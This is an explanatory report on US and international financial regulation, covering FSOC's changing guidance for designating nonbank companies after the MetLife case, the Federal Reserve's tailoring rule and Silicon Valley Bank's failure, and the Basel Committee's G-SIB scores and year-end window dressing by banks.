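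The law firm Dechert, co-counsel for the US Chamber of Commerce (a business lobby), welcomed this part of the ruling. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* argues that the Council can't know whether a designation does more harm than good without knowing its costs.

The Council set out its objections in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). In the *Michigan* case, the agency could act only if regulation was "appropriate", whereas section 113 lets the Council decide which additional factors are appropriate to consider. Congress explicitly required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act, but not in section 113. The Council also argued that even if the cost of designation affected a company's finances, nobody had shown convincingly that this would increase the damage from the company's distress.

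These objections seem strong. Collyer's link between cost and risk depended partly on the 2012 guidance, so it weakened once the Council stopped considering vulnerability to failure. Dechert's argument is better as a case for changing section 113 than as a reading of it. Still, the Supreme Court also wrote in *Michigan* that reasonable regulation ordinarily involves considering both advantages and disadvantages, and another judge could apply that principle to a designation.

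### How the appeal ended

The Treasury announced an appeal on April 7, 2016, the day the court unsealed the opinion. Dechert predicted that the Council's members at the time would leave long before the appeal was decided. The Council and MetLife settled the case in 2018, under a new administration, and MetLife stayed out of the stricter tier.

As FSOC later described the settlement, the Council maintained that the designation had been lawful, and MetLife gave up the right to argue that the part of the opinion about cost would bind the Council in future cases. In February 2018 the district court declined to vacate part of the opinion, but noted that the opinion did not bind the other 93 federal district courts. The next company to challenge a designation could sue in Washington or in its home district, and the judge could decide the question of cost differently.

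### Four versions of the guidance

After the settlement, the Council adopted much of what MetLife had asked for. Its 2019 guidance required a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely a company was to fall into distress. The Council dropped both requirements in 2023, under a different administration, and proposed restoring them in March 2026.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
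| Order of approach | No set order | Activities first; designation only if that fails | No set order | Activities first; designation only if that fails |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes; benefits must justify costs | No | Yes; benefits must justify costs |
| Likelihood of distress | Disputed: the court found that the guidance required an assessment, the Council that it did not | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed, but distress need not be likely |
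| "Threat to financial stability" | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for economic activity | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| Steps before a proposed designation | Three stages; the company learns of the review in the third | Two stages; the company can take part from the first | Two stages, with at least 60 days' notice before the vote to begin the second | As in 2023, plus suggested remedies and generally 180 days to address the risk |

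The 2012 and 2023 columns are broadly similar, as are the 2019 and 2026 columns. The main exception is procedure, where the Council has kept adding protections for companies. The two-stage process lets a company meet the staff and submit evidence much earlier than MetLife could.

### Activities first

Under the activities-based approach, which Edward DeMarco had preferred to designating Prudential, the Council first takes a risky activity to the existing regulators. For example, if insurers were all lending out securities in a dangerous way, the Council would go to insurance regulators before considering whether to designate the largest insurer.

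Under the FSOC proposal of 2026, the Council would monitor markets for potential risks and would usually begin with informal steps such as sharing information between agencies. It could also write to a member agency to request a written plan, with a timetable, by a set date. If the agency's response was inadequate, the Council could publish a formal recommendation under section 120 of the Act. These recommendations are not binding. Where no federal or state regulator is responsible for the activity, the Council could only ask Congress for new legislation. It would consider designating a company if these steps did not solve the problem.

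The Council had already heard from supporters and opponents of this approach while preparing the 2023 guidance. Of the 47 comment letters it received, 24 came from companies and trade associations, mostly in investment management and insurance, and 13 came from advocacy groups. Some commenters shared DeMarco's worry that designation burdens one company and leaves its rivals alone. They also thought that existing regulators knew their industries better and could sometimes act faster. Others argued that designation is more precise when the danger comes from a single company, especially one that combines several kinds of business under different regulators. One commenter added that designation is a better deterrent because companies can sometimes rearrange their business to escape rules on a particular activity.

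Both sides have a point, because the right approach depends on where the risk comes from. If hundreds of funds use the same fragile funding, designating one of them achieves little. But before AIG's 2008 rescue, the risk was concentrated in one company, and existing regulators had failed to deal with it. The 2023 guidance let the Council choose either approach in each case. Under the 2019 version and the 2026 proposal, it would have to try the slower approach first, even when the problem plainly lay in one company, although it could still use its emergency power.

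One commenter in 2023 cited an estimate by two former chairs of the Council and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve that designation under the 2019 guidance would take six years or more. In the toy model from earlier sections, a longer wait makes companies less willing to shrink to avoid designation. Suppose a company would have to shrink by d units to become safe enough to avoid designation, that it otherwise faces a 50% chance of designation, and that the burden of the stricter tier is 100, spread evenly over ten years. With k = 1, as before, companies up to 7.1 units too large would shrink if designation were immediate. The limit falls to 6.6 units with MetLife's 17-month wait and to 4.5 with a six-year wait.

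Here, unlike in the earlier examples, the regulator wants the shrinking, so delay makes the power less useful. These figures exclude any new rules that other regulators impose in the meantime, which could reduce the danger without a designation.

### The standard of severe damage

Under the 2026 proposal, the Council can begin the activities-based approach in response to a "risk" that could do "significant damage" to the economy, but designation requires a "threat" of "severe damage". The Council argues that the higher standard is right for designation because the Council has so many other tools. It has not quantified either term, so it's unclear how much worse severe damage is than significant damage.

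In 2023 the Council had rejected the same standard as too high. It argued that the severity of a crisis may not be apparent until it is too late, and that Congress wanted it to act on emerging threats. Some commenters pointed out that the Act requires only that a company's distress *could* threaten stability, while the 2019 definition seemed to require proof that the economy *would* suffer severely.

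The proposal would also have the Council treat obstacles to economic growth, including unduly burdensome financial regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. This has some logic, since a weak economy causes loan defaults. But almost any strict rule could slow growth a little, so a future Council could cite stability as a reason not to designate a company.

### Predicting failure

If two insurers would do equal damage by failing, supervising the one more likely to fail should prevent more harm. The 2026 proposal makes this argument for assessing the likelihood of distress, and suggests estimating it from market prices, accounting data and statistical models where possible.

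The Council's main objection in 2023 was that such estimates had performed badly when they mattered most. One commercial measure based on market data put AIG's probability of default below 5% until the day the Federal Reserve rescued it. The same measure passed 5% for the investment bank Lehman Brothers only about two months before the firm's bankruptcy. Lehman reported $28 billion of shareholder equity on September 10, 2008, and filed for bankruptcy five days later. Designation takes years to have its full effect, so a warning two months before a collapse is of little use.

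The Council also worried that an official finding that a company was likely to fail could start a run on it. The 2026 proposal partly avoids this problem because the Council would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would examine the factors that could cause distress and use them to judge how much good a designation would do. This test is more reasonable than a forecast of failure, and similar to the review of leverage and short-term funding that the Act already requires. But a company could go to court to challenge any probability the Council published, or its failure to publish one.

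### Weighing costs and benefits

Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would estimate the costs of a designation to the company and the economy, including higher capital requirements and more expensive credit. It would compare these with the benefits, mainly that a financial crisis would be less likely or less severe. It would quantify the costs and benefits where possible, and otherwise explain why it couldn't. This goes further than the *Michigan* decision, which required some attention to cost but not a formal cost-benefit analysis.

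A rough calculation shows why the result could be arbitrary. One commenter in 2023 cited an estimate that designation would have cost AIG between $100 million and $150 million a year in compliance, though the Council did not vouch for it. At the higher figure, if a financial crisis costs the economy $5 trillion, designation would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a crisis each year by about 1 in 33,000. If a crisis costs $1 trillion, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 6,700. Nobody can measure changes in probability this small, and estimates of what past crises cost differ by trillions of dollars.

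The costs are also hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve writes rules for a company only after the Council designates it. For a company that mainly does bank-like business, the Council suggests basing the estimate on the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets. It suggests no equivalent for an insurer such as MetLife.

Writing down the costs is still useful, because it could reveal that a cheaper remedy would work or that the company's customers would bear most of the burden. But the Council could easily choose assumptions that made the costs exceed the benefits if it opposed a designation, or the reverse if it favoured one. Requiring benefits to justify costs therefore limits the Council's discretion less than it appears to, and it gives a company's lawyers more to dispute.

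### A chance to reduce the risk first

The 2026 proposal adds a step to the first stage of a review. The Council would identify changes that the company or its regulators could make to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. If they succeeded, the Council could drop the case.

This answers one of Woodall's complaints about Prudential, that the Council had never told the company what to change. It could also make the power more effective even if the Council designates no companies. GE Capital reduced its assets and short-term funding while it was in the stricter tier, and another company might do the same to avoid entering it. In 2023, by contrast, the Council did not expect to advise companies on what to do, to delay a review while they considered changes, or to hold back because of changes they had promised but not completed.

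This adds delay, especially if a company makes only some of the changes. Outsiders also see less of the process. The Council doesn't intend to name companies under review unless they announce the review themselves, so the public might never find out if the Council accepted a weak remedy from a well-connected company.

### Has the wording mattered?

MetLife won partly because the Council had published detailed guidance and then not followed it. The guidance made the process more predictable for companies, but it also gave them more grounds to sue. The Council has learned from this and acknowledges in its 2026 proposal that it would have to give a reasoned explanation for any departure from the new guidance and admit the change.

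Rewriting the guidance also takes time. In March 2019 the Council committed to seeking public comment before changing it, and the 2023 version took effect almost nine months after it was proposed. A future Council that wanted to designate companies more freely would have to repeat this process or justify each departure from the guidance individually. Even so, three changes of direction in less than seven years would leave companies with little idea which standard will apply to them in a decade. The Council lists the uncertainty from changing its approach among the costs of the 2026 proposal.

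It's much less clear that the wording has affected how many companies the Council designates. It designated none between December 2014 and July 2024, a period that includes almost four years under the 2019 guidance and the first half-year of the 2023 version. In CIGFO's July 2026 audit, the Council said its designations committee had not met because it had no company to consider. Two other committees met regularly to monitor risks, and the inspectors general found no problem with the Council's efforts to carry out section 113. They suggested only that the designations committee's charter should require meetings when a company is under in-depth review, instead of every quarter. They did not judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because the Council was already planning to change it.

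These facts could mean that no nonbank was dangerous enough to designate, or that the Council had become unwilling to use the power after its defeat in court. Either way, a company had little reason to fear designation under any version of the guidance.

The 2026 proposal was open for comment until May 14. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), the Council discussed the comments on July 15 and was still working on a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) covers the September 29 meeting, where members discussed household finances and bank supervision and approved a budget. It does not mention a vote on the guidance. The 2023 guidance stays in force until the Council adopts a final text.

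## Silicon Valley Bank and the Federal Reserve's power over banks below $250 billion

The Federal Reserve can tighten the rules for a mid-sized bank in far fewer steps than the Council needs to designate an insurer. Congress gave the Federal Reserve this power in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was large enough to be subject to the power, but it was in the lightest of four regulatory categories when it failed five years later.

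### Section 401 and its legal test

Section 401 of the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018) raised the automatic trigger for banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. The stricter standards above the trigger cover capital, stress testing and liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice. Congress also let the Federal Reserve apply any of these standards "by order or rule" to one or more banks with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve must first do two things:

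1. Determine that the standard is appropriate, either to prevent or reduce risks to US financial stability or to promote the safety and soundness of the bank itself.
2. Consider the bank's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, financial activities and size, along with any other risk-related factors it thinks appropriate.

This test is much easier to meet than the Council's, which requires a finding that a company could threaten the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve only has to conclude that a standard would make one bank safer. Section 401 requires no supermajority, hearing or yearly review. The Federal Reserve must seek public comment before issuing a rule, but the section sets no procedure or waiting period for an order about a single bank.

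However, the power applies only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. It could discourage a bank from stopping its growth just below $250 billion, but not just below $100 billion, where p is zero in the toy model.

Congress kept some duties automatic. For example, the Federal Reserve must still run periodic stress tests of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Section 401 also did not change supervisors' ordinary authority to make banks operate safely.

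### Four categories

The Federal Reserve used its new power by issuing a general rule, *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), usually called the tailoring rule. The rule sorts banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories.

| Category | Which US banks are in it |
|---|---|
| I | Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, as identified by a scoring formula |
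| II | Others with $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | Others with $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, off-balance-sheet exposure or short-term wholesale funding |
| IV | All others with $100 billion in assets |

A bank well below $250 billion can therefore be in Category II or III if enough of its business looks risky. For example, a bank with $120 billion in assets would be in Category III if it had $80 billion of short-term wholesale funding on the Federal Reserve's weighted measure. This funding is mostly money from large investors and other firms that the bank must repay within a year.

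Some commenters argued that size alone could not justify stricter standards below $250 billion, and some urged the Federal Reserve to decide case by case. The Federal Reserve replied that the law allowed it to act on a whole class of banks, and that size was one of the factors Congress had listed. It also refused to adjust the thresholds for individual banks, because this would make the system less predictable and could weaken banks' incentive to manage their risks over the long term. But in a footnote, it said that it keeps its general authority to raise requirements case by case, without giving criteria for doing so.

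Other commenters worried that banks would trim their figures temporarily to avoid a threshold. The rule limits this by basing a move up on a four-quarter average and allowing a move down only after four consecutive quarters below the threshold. However, averaging delays the move up for a fast-growing bank. A bank with assets of $60 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion and $130 billion at the end of four successive quarters has an average of $92.5 billion and is still outside Category IV.

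Category IV banks have lighter duties than Category III banks in several areas.

| Duty | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year | Every two years |
| Stress test run by the bank, with published results | Results every two years | None |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Calculation of collateral positions | Weekly | Monthly |
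| Limit on credit exposure to a single counterparty | Yes | No |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Yes, in full or reduced form | Only with $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, and then in reduced form |

### The growth and failure of SVB

SVB mainly served technology and life-science companies. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited cash during a venture capital boom. Most of the deposits were uninsured, and SVB invested them mainly in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money.

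On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities, at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10. SVB's parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

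The company had passed $100 billion in 2021, but the Category IV requirements took effect in stages. According to the chapter on regulation in the Federal Reserve's review, SVB had to plan its capital under the stricter rules from January 2022 and meet the liquidity standards from July 2022. Its first Federal Reserve stress test would have come in 2024. The risk measures didn't move SVB to a higher category either, as its average short-term wholesale funding reached $50 billion only in December 2022, well short of the $75 billion threshold for Category III. Reaching $50 billion did trigger the reduced liquidity coverage ratio, which would have applied to SVB from the last quarter of 2023.

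### What stricter rules would have changed

The review compares SVB's duties with those it would have had if the 2018 law and the 2019 rule had never existed, not with those under Category III. The old rules were stricter than Category III in some respects, such as requiring two company-run stress tests a year, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of moving SVB up by one category. Some of the heaviest old rules would have applied to SVB even with less than $250 billion in assets, because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure from 2020.

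One of these was the full liquidity coverage ratio, under which a bank must hold enough easily sold assets to cover the net outflows expected in a 30-day crisis. SVB would have had about 91% of the required amount in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion. By February 2023 it would have had 83%, a shortfall of roughly $14 billion. It would have passed the reduced version in both months.

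If the $14 billion shortfall was 17% of the liquidity requirement, the full requirement was about $80 billion. Customers were on course to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days, so SVB could have complied in full and still run out of cash. A better argument for the rule is that it might have prevented the run, because with more liquid assets SVB might not have needed to announce a hurried sale at a loss.

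SVB would also have had to subtract from its capital any unrealised losses on securities it classed as available for sale, but not losses on those it planned to hold until they matured. This would have reduced its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still comfortably above the minimum. Even so, the lower ratio might have led SVB to raise capital earlier, when investors were calmer.

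The Federal Reserve would have stress-tested SVB from 2020 instead of 2024. SVB would also have had to test itself against scenarios based on its own weaknesses, which might have revealed the danger from rising interest rates. Neither test would have revealed that danger unless its scenarios included rising rates.

The Federal Reserve wrote that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made SVB more resilient, according to a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

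### Why supervisors acted slowly

For about two years, the Federal Reserve could have used section 401 to impose stricter standards on SVB by order. SVB was still in Category IV when it failed.

One reason is that supervisors underestimated the danger. In February 2021 SVB moved from the group that supervises banks with $10 billion to $100 billion to the group for larger banks. Its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20, but the new team inherited satisfactory ratings. In May 2021 supervisors rated SVB's liquidity "strong". In November they issued six findings about basic weaknesses in how SVB managed liquidity, but hesitated to downgrade the bank because it had received a satisfactory rating only that July.

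In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners also noticed problems with SVB's interest rate risk, but they issued a formal finding only in November 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

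The other reason, according to the review, was that supervisors were wary of seeming to impose large-bank standards on smaller banks too early, given what policymakers had told them. Using a designation power means applying stricter standards to a bank before the trigger does, so supervisors who were reluctant to do this informally were presumably even less likely to recommend a formal order.

The evidence about policy is weaker than the evidence about ratings. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called the conclusions about the change in supervisory attitude the most interesting in the review, but also "the most nebulous". Michael Barr, who led the review, also had some reason to blame his predecessor's policies. KQED reported that he had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes. However, the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that the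 staff who prepared the review had not directly supervised SVB. It also warns that they wrote with hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

### Were the existing powers enough?

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that SVB's managers and supervisors failed, but disputes that the 2018 reform was to blame. The think tank points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions.

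The review contains good evidence for part of this view, because it describes problems that supervisors didn't need section 401 to address. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, so it was not holding the buffer that Category IV already required. Supervisors should have demanded immediate action, but they treated the shortfall as an operational matter. Meanwhile, SVB's managers switched to less conservative assumptions that hid some of the risk.

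The argument is weaker for the period before July 2022. By then SVB had tripled in size and bought its long-term securities, and the liquidity standards for large banks did not yet apply to it. Supervisors could still have pressed it to change, but they would have had to argue from general principles of safety. Under the old rules, SVB would have faced specific requirements even if no one had recognised that it was dangerous.

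The SVB case supports automatic triggers more than designation powers, because an order under section 401 depends on the same supervisory judgment that failed at the bank. Supervisors who rated SVB's liquidity as strong would hardly have ordered special liquidity standards for it. Supervisors must still enforce automatic rules, as the ignored stress tests show, but they can at least point to a breach.

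SVB is a single, unrepresentative case. If supervisors had privately persuaded another fast-growing bank to hold more cash, the public would probably never have heard about it.

The case also provides no direct evidence about threshold gaming. SVB grew past $100 billion and was below $250 billion because it had not yet grown that far. The review suggests that SVB might have limited its size or its foreign exposure if the old rules had remained, but that is speculation.

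### Plans to raise the thresholds

The current debate about raising the thresholds offers better evidence of avoidance. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026) relays a September 2026 Reuters report in which banks complain that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, and argue that the thresholds encourage banks to hold down their assets. People familiar with the plans also told Reuters that mid-sized banks had put off mergers for fear of crossing a threshold. Banks have an interest in making this case, but the incentive is plausible.

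Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve planned to raise the $700 billion threshold to nearly $1 trillion and, for some requirements, the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion. The changes would reflect inflation and economic growth since 2019. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had suggested in January that the Fed could adjust the thresholds in line with the size of the economy.

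EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* on December 1, 2026 that the Federal Reserve was considering a way to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. In 2019 the Fed had rejected automatic adjustment as too complex and uncertain, and promised periodic reviews instead.

Higher thresholds would let banks grow further before meeting stricter rules, but some banks would have a reason to stop just below $150 billion instead of $100 billion. Only Congress can change the $250 billion trigger or end the required stress tests for banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's power to issue orders would still begin at $100 billion. That power would matter more than it does now, because a fast-growing bank with $140 billion in assets would escape some Category IV duties unless the Federal Reserve imposed them on it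 individually.

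## Scores for systemically important banks, and supervisors' power to depart from them

The scoring formula that puts a US bank in the Federal Reserve's Category I comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators that sets international standards. The formula identifies global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and determines how much extra capital each needs. Supervisors may override the result, but only in exceptional cases. Banks can lower their scores by shrinking for a few days at the end of the year, when the Committee measures them. In 2024 the Committee responded by proposing to measure them more often, rather than by overriding more scores.

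### How the score works

The Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2021) describes 13 indicators in five categories: size, cross-border activity, connections to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score, which the Committee rounds to the nearest whole number.

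The sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add by judgment. A bank that scores at least 130 is a G-SIB and enters one of five buckets. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the extra capital for each bucket as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans for more than safe ones. This extra capital must be common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The last column shows the November 2026 list, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

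| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The trigger is a share, so it doesn't need the periodic increases that US banks want for the Federal Reserve's dollar thresholds. The Committee fixed the cut-off at the end of 2012. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, the sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion to €112 trillion, so the exposures that earn 130 points for size rose from about €860 billion to €1.46 trillion. The drawback is that a bank's score also depends on other banks. It can rise because a competitor shrank or because the bank's home currency strengthened against the euro.

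The Committee designed the score to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. It has therefore avoided the argument about predicting distress that recurred throughout the MetLife case.

### A bank just below the cut-off

The next table uses an invented bank but real sample totals for the end of 2024. "Level 3" assets have no reliable market price. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that banks negotiate directly with customers or each other, and their notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate payments.

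| Category | Indicator | Sample total (€ billion) | Example bank (€ billion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 112,282 | 1,347 | 120 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 26,525 | 398 | 150 |
| | Liabilities | 21,778 | 305 | 140 |
| Connections | Assets with financial firms | 11,305 | 136 | 120 |
| | Liabilities to financial firms | 11,117 | 145 | 130 |
| | Securities issued | 20,204 | 222 | 110 |
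| Hard to replace | Assets in custody | 227,864 | 1,823 | 80 |
| | Payments | 3,448,906 | 41,387 | 120 |
| | Underwriting | 9,105 | 91 | 100 |
| | Trading volume | 493,546 | 4,936 | 100 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives (notional) | 715,872 | 15,000 | 210 |
| | Level 3 assets | 756 | 11 | 146 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 4,445 | 68 | 153 |

Indicators count equally within their category, except that underwriting and trading volume each have half the weight of custody or payments. The bank's category scores are 120, 145, 120, 100 and 169. They average 131 after rounding, which puts the bank in bucket 1. If it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €5 billion of extra capital.

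Suppose the bank cuts the notional amount of its derivatives by 12% in late December, from €15 trillion to €13.2 trillion. Its complexity score falls from 169 to 161 and its overall score to 129, so it is no longer a G-SIB. The money at stake is much less than the €1.8 trillion cut, because notional amounts are only the sums used to calculate payments. Two banks that swap fixed for floating interest on €100 million may owe each other only a small fraction of that sum each year. The bank could make the cut by closing some contracts early, postponing new ones until January, or cancelling contracts that offset each other.

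This works only if other banks don't do the same. If every bank in the sample also cut its derivatives by 12%, the example bank's share wouldn't change and it would still score 131. If only one bank shrinks, every other bank's share rises slightly, which may push a competitor over a threshold.

### The rules for supervisory judgment

Supervisors can in principle add a bank that scores 129, or move a G-SIB to a different bucket. The Basel Committee sets four conditions:

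1. Overrides should be rare and limited to exceptional cases.
2. They must concern the damage a bank's failure would do, not its likelihood.
3. Opinions about how well a country regulates banks, or handles failing ones, should play no part.
4. The supporting information must be well documented and verifiable, and should be both quantitative and qualitative.

Supervisors can draw part of their evidence from ancillary indicators, which banks report but which don't count toward the score. The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) list total revenue and foreign revenue among them. Supervisors can also use facts that no indicator captures well, such as a major restructuring.

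Once a bank has its mechanical score, its home supervisor, or a host supervisor in another country where it operates, can propose an adjustment. The Committee then makes a recommendation to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Committee. A proposed adjustment must make a material difference to the bank, for example by changing its capital requirement.

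A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for other authorities. The Committee explains that its standards are minimums, which a home supervisor is free to exceed. The arrangement also makes it harder for regulators to favour their own banks or burden foreign competitors. Because regulators from other countries review each proposal, it protects against capture better than the US powers do.

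However, the rules make it difficult to use judgment against the example bank. Its home supervisor is best placed to propose adding it, but may not want to put it at a disadvantage. A foreign supervisor would face a higher burden of proof and would have to consider the home supervisor's views. Either could show that the bank's derivatives were larger in November and January than on December 31, which is verifiable evidence of its usual importance. But a gap of two points does not look exceptional, especially if many other banks also shrink in December. Even if supervisors did add the bank, it would face only the requirement it would have had without shrinking, with no penalty for trying to avoid it.

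### When judgment has changed the result

The Committee's original 2011 rules recorded 27 banks that qualified by score and two that their home supervisors had added by judgment. In the most important use of supervisory judgment since then, the Committee agreed in May 2022 to lower the scores of G-SIBs based in the European banking union, a group of countries with a common bank supervisor and a common system for dealing with failing banks.

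The adjustment follows a formula. The Committee calculates how far a bank's score would fall if its cross-border business within the union counted as domestic, and subtracts 66% of that reduction from the score. For example, if a bank scores 345 and would score 315 with the union treated as one country, its score falls by 66% of the 30-point difference, or about 20 points. This brings it to about 325 and moves the bank from bucket 3 to bucket 2. The adjustment can change a bank's bucket but can't remove it from the list.

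BNP Paribas moved from bucket 3 to bucket 2 on the next list, in November 2022, though changes in its business may also have contributed. A new Basel consultation could make the preferential treatment of European banks more permanent, according to *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity* (Mok, 2026).

There is a reasonable argument for the adjustment. The Committee counts cross-border activity partly because a failing bank is harder to deal with when several countries have to coordinate, and the banking union was meant to reduce that problem. But the adjustment applies every year to a whole class of banks, so the Committee has in effect used its power over individual cases to change the formula for one region. Such an adjustment isn't rare or exceptional, and it is hard to reconcile with the condition that the quality of a jurisdiction's arrangements for failing banks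 should play no part.

Most bucket changes come from the scores. The FSB (2025) moved Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China up a bucket and Deutsche Bank down one, and attributed the changes largely to the complexity of the banks' activities. In 2026, BNP Paribas's surcharge was set to rise to 2% and that of the Japanese bank MUFG to fall to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). According to 第一财经, the FSB again cited changes in the banks' business, with complexity having the largest effect.

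The Basel Committee publishes banks' scores and buckets, so outsiders can compare the two to look for overrides. This is much more transparent than the US Council's private reviews.

### Evidence that banks shrink at year-end

Regulators call a bank's temporary shrinking before a reporting date "window dressing". It is hard to prove that the G-SIB score causes it, because trading slows around Christmas anyway, and bank levies, annual accounts and other capital rules also use year-end figures.

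Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) addressed this problem in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a working paper for the Basel Committee. They used confidential quarterly data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks accounted for 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives by notional amount. The data ran from 2010 to 2022, so they covered several years before the framework took effect in 2016.

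The researchers compared banks close to a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after 2016. A bank two points above a threshold can save a lot of capital by shrinking slightly, while one in the middle of a bucket gains nothing. Suppose that before 2016 both types of bank cut their derivatives by 4% at year-end, and that afterwards the banks near a threshold cut by 10% and the others by 5%. The one-point increase among the others would reflect general changes in the market. The remaining five points of the increase among the banks near a threshold would be the estimated effect of the framework. (These percentages are invented to illustrate the method.)

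After adjusting for differences in size, business model, capital and location, the researchers found that the two groups behaved similarly before 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more than the other group. Naylor and colleagues estimated that the framework caused year-end reductions of about €30 trillion, roughly 5% of global activity and half of the total year-end drop. Their shorter summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives a range of 3% to 5% of global activity.

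The effect is surprisingly large, given that the notional amount of derivatives makes up only 6.67% of the score. Derivatives may be one of the easiest indicators to reduce for a short time. They also belong to the complexity category, which the FSB identified as the main cause of bucket changes in 2025 and 2026. Some of the most easily managed figures are therefore also influential, though this does not show that any of the banks that moved had window-dressed.

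The evidence for repos is weaker. In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back later, usually within days, so the bank can easily let the deal lapse before a reporting date. Naylor and colleagues found that banks with more to gain from a lower score also cut repos more, but they treated this result with caution because it was less statistically robust.

They also cite earlier research on year-end shrinking by Garcia and colleagues, who compared European banks' year-end scores with estimates from the neighbouring quarter-ends. Garcia and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2020 as many as 13 banks had lower capital requirements because of the year-end drop, and that three of these avoided G-SIB status entirely. Some of the drop probably had ordinary seasonal causes, so not all 13 banks were necessarily gaming the framework. Still, supervisors evidently did not use their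 judgment to put the three back on the list.

In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, Pliszka and Schlam also found patterns that suggest window dressing. Studies that Naylor and colleagues review suggest that capital-markets banks can do it more easily than retail banks, because trading positions are easier to reduce for a few days than mortgages or branch deposits. Since scores are relative, this can shift part of the capital burden onto banks with less flexible businesses.

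Window dressing can also disrupt markets. When many banks withdraw at once, clients find it harder to borrow or trade, and prices can swing sharply. One of the studies estimated that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 25% at year-end. A shock on those days could therefore do more damage than usual. A bank that shrinks for a week reduces its own risk only briefly and may create risks for others, unlike a firm that stays smaller all year.

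### Why the Committee chose averages

In March 2024, alongside the working paper, the Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. The proposal covered most of the indicators, according to a letter from an association of large US banks (Financial Services Forum, 2024). The Committee favoured averages of daily values as the default but also asked for views on using less frequent data, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*.

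Averages suit this problem better than overrides. To use overrides, supervisors would have to establish how much of each bank's December drop was strategic, and the rules allow supervisory judgment only in rare cases. Averaging requires no finding about motives and treats every bank alike. It also corrects the shares of banks that were never near a threshold, which matters because each bank's score depends on the sample total.

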